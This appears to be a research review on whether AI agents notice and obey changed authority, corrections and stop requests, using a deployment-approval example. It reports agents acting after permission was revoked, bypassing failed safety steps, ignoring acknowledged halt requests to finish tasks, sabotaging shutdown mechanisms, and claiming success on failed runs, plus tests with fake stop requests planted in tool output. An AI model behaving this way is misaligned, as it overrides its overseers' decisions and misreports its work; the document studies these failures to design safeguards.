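The first column makes the models look more careless than they were. In 22 of the 36 runs, the tools the agent had without a signal couldn't reveal the change in authority, so any agent that finished the task did so without authority. In the other 14, the agent could have found the change by rereading the record. Sonnet still acted without authority in nine of those 14 runs, GPT in eight and Gemma in 13.

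Notices worked very well for the three stronger models. Qwen's failures were partly due to timing. In 12 of the 15, it sent the change together with the preparation, before a notice could arrive. In 22 pairs of Qwen runs that were identical up to the change and had the notice arrive in time, unauthorized completions fell from 14 to 3. The status tool helped GPT, which nearly always used it, much more than Sonnet, which used it in only a third of its runs. It made little difference to the other models.

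But a notice can't help if the model has no turn in which to read it. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause for a person's approval and then run the waiting action without rechecking anything. In tests with all five models, Santos-Grueiro changed the facts during that pause, and LangChain carried out all 28 waiting actions without authority. In matching runs with the check added, it blocked all 28.

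An agent's own actions can invalidate an approval it was given. All five models at some point asked a person to approve two changes to the same ticket together. The first change moved the ticket to a new version, so the second no longer matched what the person had approved. LangChain made the second change anyway.

A test with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, covered whole jobs from fixing a bug to publishing the code. The release service revoked the permission to publish to production (the live system) just after the agent had read it, and gave no notice. When the service checked only that the code and its destination were unchanged, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published without permission in all 12 of their runs. The code passed its tests every time. When the service also checked the permission, none of the 12 attempts reached production. In 11 of those runs the agent then published to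 a staging system (a rehearsal copy), for which it had separate permission, and in one it stopped. The release instructions had named staging as the fallback. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even when the permission wasn't revoked.

Task-completion scores can fail to show that an agent acted after its permission was withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro ran three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of agents, and withdrew the customer's permission just before the agent's first change. The agents made 13 unauthorized changes, and the official scoring program gave full credit for every one.

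### What holds by construction

No unauthorized change got past the full check in any of these studies. That follows from the design, because in most of them the same rule determined which changes the service accepted and which the study counted as authorized. As expected, a service with no permission check still published after a revocation. The experiments are more informative about what the agents did, how much legitimate work survived and how long the checks took.

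Santos-Grueiro proved the guarantee itself with the proof checker Lean. The proof assumes that every protected change goes through the service, that the check and the write happen as one indivisible step, and that the policy covers every relevant fact. The guarantee that a live approval was given for the current version also assumes that the issuers of the signed statements are honest and give each justification a unique name.

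In *The Detour Is the Danger*, a November 2026 study of agents recovering from failures, Ma, Li and colleagues tested a similar design on 112 scripted operations that relied on outdated authority, including file changes, uploads, database queries and payments. Their first version relied on the authority recorded at the start of the session and rejected none of the operations. A second version checked the current authority before each operation and rejected all 112. It still allowed all 16 recoveries in which the authority remained valid, and another 16 in which the program replaced outdated evidence with fresh evidence.

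This result also follows largely from the design, since the first version could not detect a change. Because a script chose every step, the result doesn't show how an agent would behave after a refusal. However, one checking program did handle four quite different kinds of action. Ma and colleagues added payments by writing only payment-specific rules, without changing the program's core.

### Choosing which facts to check

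A service that checks authority at the moment of action can enforce only the rules in its policy. If the head of engineering announces that deployments now need two reviewers and nobody updates the deployment service, the service will still approve deployments with one. Rules can therefore still go out of date, but somebody has to update only one policy in a known place instead of thousands of copies in free text, which is a large improvement.

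Making an approval depend on too many facts can also block harmless actions. In some of the LangChain tests, an approval was tied to the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read invalidated it. In another test, Santos-Grueiro tied approvals to a counter that rose whenever anything in the service changed, and the service refused nine harmless actions. It allowed all nine when the approvals depended only on facts about the action itself.

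Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid such refusals in *Authorization Closure Graph* by recording which permissions depend on which facts. If a user books flights for two passengers and then changes the second passenger's date, the system withdraws permission for that passenger's flight, which depended on the old date, and keeps everything agreed for the first. If the new flight costs $120 and the user had set a limit of $100, the system asks only about the limit. A deployment service built this way could keep the first reviewer's approval when the rule changed and ask only for a second. But developers have to write the rules about what depends on what, so the system can still miss a fact they forgot.

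### Actions that avoid the service

The check also fails if the agent can act by another route. An agent with a login for the live server could copy the new code there directly, and the deployment service would never receive a request.

Agents do look for other routes when blocked, even without meaning to break a rule. Ma and colleagues gave seven models tasks with a required safety step, such as scanning a file before uploading it, and made that step fail temporarily. In 41 of 249 runs, the agent then went on without the protection. In 68 runs of another experiment, agents continued towards an unprotected action after a tool correctly confirmed that the protection was missing.

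The usual safeguard is to withhold the necessary credentials from the agent, so that only the service can make the change. In the OpenHands test, the release service kept the code repository outside the agent's working environment. This is practical for a deployment system but harder for an agent that works in a person's email account and files, where almost every program can change something.

Some actions are complete before the service can check them. If an agent includes customer records in a request to an outside supplier, the supplier has the records even if it then refuses the request. The check would have to happen before the data leaves the company. Even that check couldn't recall data the agent sent while its permission was still valid.

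### Outages and refusals

A service that hard-fails, refusing to act when it can't confirm the current authority, will stop legitimate work whenever the approval service is down. Ma and colleagues' second version rejected 112 operations, 16 of them because it couldn't check whether the person still had permission. For a deployment, a delay is usually better than an unauthorized release. That may not hold for an urgent repair to a failing system, so a company would want a separately authorized emergency procedure for such repairs.

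A refusal also leaves the agent with an unfinished task. In Santos-Grueiro's 18 tasks, each model had 42 protected runs that offered a legitimate way to continue, such as waiting for a test to finish. GPT found it in 30 runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine. Anthropic's service refused Fable's other 13 runs.

Telling an agent how to recover from a blocked action can help it finish its task. In Ma and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when a safety step failed and the program only blocked the unsafe action. It completed 21 of 33 when the program also gave guidance on how to recover safely, with the same tools available. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The deployment service should therefore report that the release needs a second reviewer, not just return an error. That message also corrects the agent's outdated belief when it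 tries to deploy.

Without such a correction, an agent may spend hours preparing a release that the service will reject. Early notices prevent that wasted work, and the check at the service catches changes made after the agent last looked.

### Instructions that no service can enforce

Instructions about style or judgement, such as how cautiously to word release notes, have no token to cancel, and a service can't enforce them well. A publishing service could search the notes for a banned word, but it couldn't reliably judge whether their advice was cautious enough. The company could have a person or another model review each text before publication, but that reviewer would also need the current instruction and would have to interpret it.

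A service can't fully enforce even the two-reviewer rule. It can count two approvals and confirm that they apply to the right code, but it can't verify that the agent chose suitable reviewers or described the risks to them fairly. For these decisions, the company still depends on the agent having the current instruction and following it.

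## Do agents look for corrections and act on them?

Where no service can enforce an instruction, a company has to rely on the model. How far it can do so depends on whether the agent checks that an old instruction still applies, follows the current version when its context also contains older ones, and stops mid-task when told to. Recent models are good at following a correction that is already in their context, but they often don't look for new ones.

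### Checking an inherited memory

An agent that takes over a long-running job may inherit more notes than it can verify, so it must choose which to check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* tested that choice in a simulated business whose results were getting worse. The agent inherited six one-line memories, one of which banned a targeted discount because an earlier trial had hurt customer retention. A newer record later withdrew the ban, but the memory was not updated. The agent could open the source records of two memories, and if it opened the one behind the ban, it also received the newer record. A competitor then cut its prices, which made a discount more attractive, and the agent had to choose among five actions.

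Six Claude and GPT models opened the source of the prohibition in only 20.1% of 900 runs. They opened the source in 66.9% of runs when the same memory had a neutral remark instead, so they apparently treated a firm prohibition as settled.

When the prohibition was out of date and the agent chose both checks itself, it followed the outdated memory in 116 of 150 runs (77.3%). All 32 agents that had seen the newer record decided correctly, compared with 2 of the other 118. Redirecting one of the two checks to the newer record raised correct decisions from 34 to 145 of 150. In the remaining five runs, the agent read the newer record but chose another action for separate reasons. The same change raised correct decisions from 92 to 247 of 250 across ten other models.

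Redirecting a check required knowing in advance which memory was out of date, so it measures the size of the problem and isn't a remedy. Giving agents more checks also helped:

| Records the agent could open | Opened the source of the prohibition | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

The agents queued the prohibition for checking, but put it near the end. This does little harm when there are six memories, but a lot when there are six hundred.

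Agents did much better than expected when one added sentence told them to prefer memories that stated a limit or prohibition on an action they were considering. In a store with three such memories, one of them outdated, correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150 with two checks. With only one check, agents reached the outdated memory in 43.7% of runs, not far above the one in three they would get by picking a limit at random. The sentence directed them to limits in general without identifying the one that had changed. Showing the date of the newest source record beside each memory made no clear difference.

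The same sentence might fail for the reviewer rule, because "One reviewer may approve a deployment" reads as a permission, and an agent looking for prohibitions could skip it. It would be safer to tell the agent to check every memory that a hard-to-reverse action depends on.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) makes the general argument that the need for a check depends on the action as well as the memory. In the simplest case, where a check always reveals a change, it is worth making if

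*pL* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the memory is out of date, *L* is the loss from acting on it and *c* is the cost of checking. If there is one chance in a thousand that the reviewer rule has changed, and an unauthorised release would cost $10,000, the expected loss is $10. Fetching the policy costs a fraction of a cent. The agent should therefore check before every deployment, even though it will nearly always find that nothing has changed.

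### Changes that the request doesn't mention

An agent with unlimited searches may still not use them. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models with web search on events that happened after their training data ended. For example, Anne Hidalgo left office as mayor of Paris in March 2026. The researchers asked directly whether she was still mayor, and indirectly by requesting leaders of major European capitals who could sign a pledge for their cities. They kept only indirect requests for which the model, without search, named the outdated person every time.

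The models almost always found the change when asked directly, but did worse when they had to think of checking. These are the results at high reasoning effort with each company's own search tool:

| Model | Deaths, asked directly | Deaths, indirect request | Ends of office, asked directly | Ends of office, indirect request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
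| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Most failures on requests involving deaths happened because the model didn't search. When every model had the same search tool, Opus 4.7 ran no searches for 68% of these requests at low effort and 23% at high effort, although its system prompt told it to search before answering time-sensitive questions. When it made at least two searches, it was right nearly 80% of the time. More reasoning helped most models by making them search. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 35.5% at low effort to 94.5% at high effort.

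Phukan and colleagues suspect that models more readily check who holds an office because people expect office-holders to change. An approval policy might change once in three years, so an agent could easily assume it needs no checking.

### Agents that stop checking after a success

An agent's own record of success can make it check even less. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task with a small calendar, task-list or mail service. They then changed one detail of the service without announcing it and gave the models another task of the same kind. In one case, they renamed the calendar's participant field from `attendees` to `guests`. The new tool definition in the agent's context listed `guests`, but the agent still wrote `attendees`. The calendar accepted the call, ignored the unknown field, and saved an event with nobody invited.

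With complete documentation available, agents new to the task succeeded in 88% to 100% of runs, depending on the kind of change. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%. The highest of these figures came from cases like the calendar, where the new definition was already in the context. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before their first attempt. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent told the user it had finished the task. Success fell with more experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

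This weakens the case for relying on updated tool descriptions. Even if the harness immediately puts a deployment tool's new description in the context, an agent that has already deployed ten times that day may repeat its last call.

Xu and colleagues tried several additions to the context. The first column of results is for services whose documentation explained the change, and the second is for services whose documentation left it out:

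| Addition | Success, full documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Version numbers and a notice that the service had been updated | 50% | – |
| System-prompt instruction to check the documentation | 29% | – |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to read back the saved result and fix mistakes | 91% | 69% |

The instruction in the system prompt worked for the first task, when 98% of agents looked at the documentation, but only 4% did so for the second. Reading back the result was the most dependable remedy, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. It also wouldn't catch a breach of the reviewer rule, because an agent that reads back a deployment with one approval will find the right code running on the right server.

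None of the six models was a Claude or GPT model, and their behavior varied. Qwen3.8-Flash read back every result without being told to and nearly always recovered.

### Following the current version

Once an agent has both versions of an instruction in its context, it has to use the newer one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models lists that repeatedly assigned new values to a variable and asked for the latest value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, made almost no mistakes when the variable had only one value, however long the list. It was right 91% of the time when a 20-line list contained two old values, and 38% of the time when an 80-line list contained eight. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable.

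Newer models handle this well. In a harder version, 256 old identifiers came before the current one, and a later message repeated one of the old identifiers but marked it as obsolete. GPT-4o, with brief reasoning, gave the current identifier in 4 of 36 cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave it in 34, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave it in all 36. A reviewer rule that has changed two or three times is unlikely to confuse the newer models.

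Agents can also apply withdrawals. Guo and colleagues wrote 24 planning problems in which up to 96 messages set, replaced or withdrew requirements such as a budget or a room size. Some requirements applied to every project and others to only one, and a withdrawal cancelled only the message it named. Each model received 96 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the best plan for 95 of them, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for 92 each, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 88. Every plan that the scoring program could read was the best one. The other responses broke the required format, ran out of space or never arrived.

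Performance fell sharply when no line contained the current value and the model had to work it out. In a second set of tests, a log listed 2,048 operations on 16 storage slots. Each operation rearranged the contents of two to four slots, unless it had been aborted or run in a test environment. The model had to name the item now in one slot without using any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 18, named the wrong item in 13, and reached its output limit in the other nine. When given the final contents of the slots, both models answered all 40 correctly.

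Simple slips are a more likely cause of Opus's 13 wrong answers than a preference for outdated information. All 13 were earlier occupants of the slot, but the items had moved so often that almost any wrong answer would have been one. In one failure that the researchers traced, Opus followed an item back correctly through 210 moves and got the next one wrong. Even a model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time would complete a chain of 300 moves only 22% of the time.

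Ordinary software can replay such a log correctly, so a harness should do the replay and give the model the result. Even a partial result helps. GPT-5.6 Sol got none of four pilot logs right, but got all four right when the researchers inserted an accurate list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations. Likewise, a company that has amended its approval policy a dozen times should send agents the consolidated policy, not only the latest amendment.

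Corrections that only refer to an earlier line may also be harder to follow. In logs of 1,024 lines, some operations stayed pending until a later line confirmed or cancelled them by number. Opus answered 12 of 17 questions correctly on these logs, and 16 of 17 when each effect appeared on the line where it happened. With so few cases the difference could be chance, but writing out the new rule instead of "item 876 is withdrawn" takes little effort.

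### Why old copies can outweigh a correction

When a model answers with an old value, it may have lost the current one or failed to select it. To find out which, Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations. When the model gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. With shuffled labels, the figure was between 3.2% and 6.4%. The activations therefore still contained the current value, although a probe can't show whether the model was using it.

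The selection depends partly on attention. For each token it produces, a model gives every earlier position in the text a weight, and draws more information from positions with higher weights. If position *i* has the score *s<sub>i</sub>*, its weight is

*a<sub>i</sub>* = *e*<sup>*s<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*s<sub>j</sub>*/*T*</sup>,

where *T* controls how strongly high scores dominate. This formula is called softmax. Guo and colleagues analyse a simplified model with one layer, in which the chance of copying a value equals its weight.

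Suppose the two-reviewer rule contributes 2 to the sum, and four copies of the one-reviewer rule contribute 1 each. The model then selects the current rule with probability

2 / (2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3,

even though the current rule has twice the weight of any single old copy. In the researchers' analysis every old value is different, so the current one would still be the likeliest single answer. But the company's four old copies all give the same answer, so "one reviewer" gets two thirds of the total. Removing three of them would raise the current rule's share to two thirds. Without removing any, the current rule would have to contribute 36 to reach 90%.

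Real models have many layers and can learn to favour the latest value, as the results for GPT-5 and Gemini suggest. The formula explains why old copies can add up, but it doesn't predict how often a particular model will fail.

Guo and colleagues measured the effect in open models as the share of attention going to old values,

*ρ*<sub>old</sub> = *A*<sub>old</sub> / (*A*<sub>old</sub> + *A*<sub>current</sub>),

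where each *A* is the total attention on values of that kind. They call a shift towards old values attention drift. In Qwen, the share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama the difference was only 1.2 points, which could be zero, so attention drift may not explain Llama's mistakes. Interventions give stronger evidence of a cause, though only in small models. In Pythia-160M, removing the attention components that most favoured old values corrected 38.4% of the errors, compared with 8.7% for components picked at random.

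The researchers also tried a repair that leaves the weights alone. They added a number *β* to the attention scores of the current value and subtracted it from those of the old ones. With *T* = 1, this multiplies the current value's advantage by *e*<sup>2*β*</sup>, so in the reviewer example a *β* of 1 would raise the current rule's share from 33% to 79%. For comparison, they left the attention alone and added a reminder of the current value just before the question. These are some of the results:

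| Model | Correct before | Correct with adjusted attention | Correct with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% |

The researchers used one fixed *β* for Qwen2.5-14B, but it barely helped. They adjusted *β* to each prompt for the other three models. Both approaches required a program to find the current value in the text first, and a program that can do that could just add the reminder instead. A company that uses a model through an online service usually can't change the model's attention.

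A first correction has to name the rule it replaces, but later reminders should probably give only the current rule, at least for weak models. Moving a sentence that described an old value as "no longer current" closer to the question raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B answered with the old value from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never answered with the old value with the sentence in either position.

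### Stopping partway through a task

Some revocations need the agent to stop at once. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) asked agents to do a routine check of a server's disk, memory and load. After their first or second command, he sent a request for any automated agent to halt, run nothing further and report back. The request appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

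GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini carried on in all 40 runs despite a request to halt. They mentioned the request in all 20 runs where it was a message, typically after finishing the check, so noticing it wasn't enough to make them stop. They didn't mention it in any of the 20 runs where it was in the command output. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, stopped in 16 of 20 runs with the request in the command output.

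How readily agents stopped also depended on when they were asked, so testing whether a model will decline a task doesn't show whether it will abandon one it has started. When a server's login banner asked agents to leave before they had started the task, GPT-4o mini left in all 20 runs and Gemini in only 11.

Ignoring a halt in command output may not be a fault, because tool output has no authority in the instruction hierarchy. The 20 runs in which the models acknowledged a direct message and kept working are more worrying.

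Munirathinam then had the harness check for the halt text and end the agent's loop when it appeared. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 28 of 120 when the harness left the decision to the model. The harness also let all 60 runs without a halt request continue. The perfect stop rate follows from the design, since the model gets no further turn after the harness detects the text. The result confirms that the mechanism worked with all six models' tool calls. An operator who needs a guaranteed stop should use something like it.

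Most of these models are old. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer ones by inserting stop requests into recordings of agents at work. It used 150 recordings, six wordings of the request and ten positions per recording, for 63,000 tests across the seven models. The system instructions named a trusted operator, and the agent could check whether the request carried that operator's signature. Agents failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of tests on each set.

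The researchers also ran tests in which the agent had no trusted operator and no way to check the request. In a further test, they hid a fake stop request in a file or query result, where stopping would be the mistake. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
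| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

When the models had no way to verify a request, those that obeyed most readily were also the easiest to fool. Fable's 23.0% therefore seems to reflect doubt about whether the request was genuine more than unwillingness to follow it, since the figure fell to zero once Fable could check. But the instructions that introduced the check also told the agent whom to trust, so either change could have caused the improvement.

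In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after verification had confirmed the request. Agents often explained that the task came first or was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 received a stop order about its token budget, it hurried to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

Biyani and colleagues recorded only what the agent did immediately after the request, and they blocked its commands. Other models also rated the recordings of programming and command-line tasks as very likely to be tests. If the agents detected this too, they may have behaved better than they would in real use.

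An agent could also interfere with the means of stopping it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues that tested thirteen earlier models in more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The models were more likely to resist shutdown when that instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

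### What makes a correction work

Some of these findings seem to conflict. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a notice raised success only from 46% to 50%. In Santos-Grueiro's, a different notice cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's unauthorised changes from 30 of 36 runs to none. The models were different, but the content of the notices probably mattered too. Santos-Grueiro's notice gave the agent the facts, whereas Xu and colleagues' mentioned an update and referred the agent to the documentation. When Xu and colleagues put the documentation next to the request, success rose to 99%. An agent will usually comply if it receives "deployments now need two reviewers", but it may well carry on as before if it receives "the approval policy has changed, see the wiki".

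A correction's position in the context seems to matter as well as its rank. The system prompt outranks a user's message, yet the same documentation produced only 54% success when placed in the system prompt. Schlatter and colleagues found a similar result for shutdown instructions. The system prompt is also furthest in the context from the agent's next action, and neither study separated the effect of position from that of rank. The sentence that Xu and Wu added to an instruction file did work from the start of a session, perhaps because their agents had no earlier successes to copy. A system message inserted just before the action would combine high rank with a good position, but none of these studies tested one. Tool output is a poor channel for corrections because the agent may not notice them there.

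The company can therefore expect a recent model to follow a clear, current statement of the reviewer rule, but shouldn't expect the model to look for it. The harness can fetch the rule before each deployment and put it beside the request. It should also remove old copies where it can, especially if the agent runs on a small model.

### A test for current models

The evidence has important gaps. The newest models that Guo and colleagues tested on 256 old values were GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Xu and colleagues tested no Claude or GPT models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released successors to the models that Biyani and colleagues tested. No study has varied a correction's wording, position and rank, along with the number of old copies, in the same task.

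A suitable test would use the deployment example. An agent would release several changes under the one-reviewer rule, so that it had its own successes to copy, and the rule would then change to two reviewers. The experiment would vary these conditions independently:

- **What the agent receives:** nothing, a notice that the policy has changed, or the new rule in full. In every case it could look up the policy.
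- **Where the message appears:** in the opening system prompt, in a system message just before the deployment, in a user message, or in tool output.
- **How many old copies remain:** none, one, or twenty across notes, summaries and plans.

The deployment service would accept every release and record the number of approvals, so the test would measure the agent's behaviour rather than the service's check. Some runs would leave the rule unchanged, to count needless delays. Others would contain a forged change, because an agent that accepts any correction would otherwise score well.

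The test would need many runs. If a model makes no unauthorised deployments in *n* independent runs, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Sonnet made none in 36 runs in Santos-Grueiro's study, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs with no unauthorised deployments for each combination of conditions.

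Companies could concentrate on delivering corrections if current models failed only when they didn't receive them. But if models also failed when the new rule was beside the request and twenty copies of the old rule were elsewhere, companies would first have to find and remove those copies.

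## Can a correction reach everything derived from the old instruction?

By the time the reviewer rule changes at ten, an agent that started at nine may have written a plan, summarised its work so far, saved some notes and given a subagent part of the work. Supporters of dependency tracking want the agent to record which sources each text came from, so that software can follow the links from the old rule and find the only work that needs reconsidering. Others argue that the links are never complete, so the agent should discard its derived work and start again from current sources.

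### Keeping the reasons for each belief

Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) gave dependency tracking its classic form. A reasoning program stores every belief together with its justifications. A justification *J* has a list *I<sub>J</sub>* of beliefs that must hold and a list *O<sub>J</sub>* of beliefs that must not. The program holds a belief *b* (calls it "in") if at least one justification is valid:

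in(*b*) ⇔ ∃*J*: every belief in *I<sub>J</sub>* is in, and no belief in *O<sub>J</sub>* is in.

Here is how this works for an agent preparing a release:

| Belief | Justifications | After the rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer is enough | Policy version 7 requires one, and there is no newer policy | Out |
| The change is approved | One reviewer is enough, and Priya has approved | Out |
| Deploy at noon | The change is approved, and the noon slot is free | Out |
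| Run the full tests at eleven | (a) The change is approved, and approved changes get full tests; (b) a customer's contract requires a test report for every release | In, because of (b) |

When version 8 of the policy arrives, "there is no newer policy" stops being true, and the first belief loses its only justification. The program provisionally withdraws everything that depended on it, then restores any belief that still has a valid reason. The noon deployment no longer goes ahead, but the tests still do because of the contract. The withdrawn beliefs stay on record, so if the company returns to one reviewer, the program can restore them without repeating the reasoning.

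Withdrawing everything first also deals with circular support. Suppose a note and a summary cite each other as sources. Each still appears to have a valid reason after the policy behind both is gone. Once the program has withdrawn both, it can't restore either one without first restoring the other.

De Kleer's assumption-based variant (1986) labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. "Deploy at noon" would carry the set {policy 7, Priya's approval, free slot}. The program can then reason under several sets of assumptions at once, which would help if the company kept policy 7 for test systems and adopted policy 8 for live ones. But the number of possible sets doubles with each new assumption.

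A simpler modern counterpart, *Agentic Unlearning* (2026), counts the sources behind each shared item in an agent's memory and deletes the item only when the count reaches zero. This protects an item that has a second source. But the count doesn't show whether an item needs both sources or only one of them. "The change is approved" needs both the old rule and Priya's approval, so it should be deleted when the rule no longer holds, even though her approval remains.

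### Following the links in an agent's memory

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their system as a truth maintenance system for memories written in ordinary language. When new evidence arrives, PACMI works like this:

1. A language model compares the evidence with stored memories and decides which ones it updates or contradicts.
2. Software marks a directly replaced memory as superseded.
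3. The software follows the links outward. A memory that the old one supported becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used that memory becomes "historical only".
4. If several paths reach the same memory, it gets the most severe status.
5. Searches about the present rank affected memories lower, but the text stays available for questions about the past. A separate check looks for questions that assume an outdated fact, and adds the correction to the prompt.

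PACMI would therefore downgrade the eleven o'clock tests that Doyle's program keeps, because a single path from the old rule is enough to trigger a downgrade. The researchers' benchmark can't measure this drawback, because each of its 100 cases has the same chain of three linked memories, and none of those memories has a second reason to support it.

The benchmark asks three questions per case. These are the shares of correct answers:

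| Method | Current fact | Question assuming the old fact | Past fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 95% | 28% | 100% |
| A model rewrites affected memories | 100% | 47% | 42% |
| Linked notes, with no tracking of validity | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Rewriting did badly on past facts because it overwrote the old values. PACMI's advantage came mostly from its check on the question, without which its overall accuracy fell from 99% to 83%. When it didn't follow the links, its errors rose only from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and the model received five entries at a time, so it usually had the new evidence in its context anyway.

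The results also depend on the large assumption, which Wang and colleagues state openly, that the links are already in place. Annotators supplied them in the study, but an agent in ordinary use would have to create them while it worked. The study doesn't test how well PACMI performs when links are missing or wrong.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines tracking with rebuilding. The system first withdraws everything derived from the changed source, so that no agent can use it during repairs. It then recomputes what ordinary software can reproduce, has a model regenerate summaries and procedures, and removes items it can't rebuild. A repaired item returns to use only after it has passed a check and the repaired items it depends on have returned.

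Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available after a change. MemoRepair left none, but this follows from its withdrawing every linked item when the set of links is complete. The amount of useful work it restored is more informative. After corrections, it restored 45.1% of the repairable items in one benchmark and 33.1% in another. After deletions, it restored 22.4% and 5.1%, because many items couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted source. Attempting every possible repair would have restored only slightly more. A company that withdraws first should therefore expect to lose a good deal of derived work, at least temporarily.

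### Links that nobody recorded

The strongest evidence for restarting is how easily the links between an instruction and what was derived from it are lost. Ding and colleagues point out that a lossy summary destroys the record that a later deletion would need to follow. If a summary includes "release approved" but doesn't name the policy, nothing in its text links the approval to the reviewer rule.

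The harness can instead link each item to everything that was in the context when the model wrote it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes DelLM, a system that keeps such links and can regenerate an affected summary from the remaining sources. But with links this broad, one changed message could invalidate most of a session, which is not much different from starting over.

Even accurate citations don't cover new information that should change a conclusion. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested memories that a model had derived from a person's records, such as a list of important contacts. Tracking only the records that the model had cited caught every change in the person's definition of "important", but missed records that became relevant later. An agent's note that "no deployment freeze is in force" has the same weakness, because a later announcement of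 a freeze wouldn't be among the sources the agent cited. Doyle's second list could handle this, but only if the agent had recorded the absence of a freeze as one of its reasons.

### When rebuilding gives the wrong answer

Deriving the values again doesn't guarantee a correct result either. In one of Xu and colleagues' comparisons, the person changed a definition that several stored values depended on. A memory system that detected nearly every change and had a model derive the values again got 6.7% of the changed values right, compared with 7.5% for a system that detected none of the changes.

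They separate the two causes of failure with

accuracy = (1 − *m*)*r* + *ma*,

where *m* is the share of changes the memory misses, *r* is the accuracy of the rebuilt values, and *a* is the accuracy of the changed values it doesn't rebuild. Suppose *m* is 10%, *r* is 25% and *a* is zero. The accuracy is 22.5%, and perfect detection would raise it only to 25%. Raising *r* to 91% would bring it to about 82%.

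Those values of *r* are realistic for the small open models in the study. Each model correctly rebuilt at most a quarter of the changed definition-based values, while ordinary code that recomputed them exactly got at least 91% right. Having the model write a program and then running it on the records closed most of the gap. A Claude model given every relevant record also came close to exact recomputation, so rebuilding is much less risky with a strong model and complete sources.

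Restarting is probably better for a morning's plan, since the agent can write a new one in minutes. The company would lose too much by discarding a memory built up over two years, and some of the original sources may no longer exist. It could instead withdraw everything that the recorded links trace to the old instruction, rebuild the items that matter, and use code wherever a rule determines the answer.

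### Recognising a change and acting on it

Neither approach helps if the agent has the right information and still plans around the old fact. The benchmark *STALE* measures this with 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions. In one scenario, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later reports a broken leg. Each scenario has three tests:

- **Recognition:** does the user still cycle to work?
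- **Resisting a false premise:** the user rides every day, so what maintenance does the bike need?
- **Action:** can the assistant suggest a commute plan for this week?

Half the scenarios change the same fact that the old memory recorded, such as the user's home city. The other half change something else that undermines the old memory, as the broken leg does. In each cell below, the first figure is for changes to the same fact and the second is for these knock-on changes:

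| System | Recognition | False premise | Action | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
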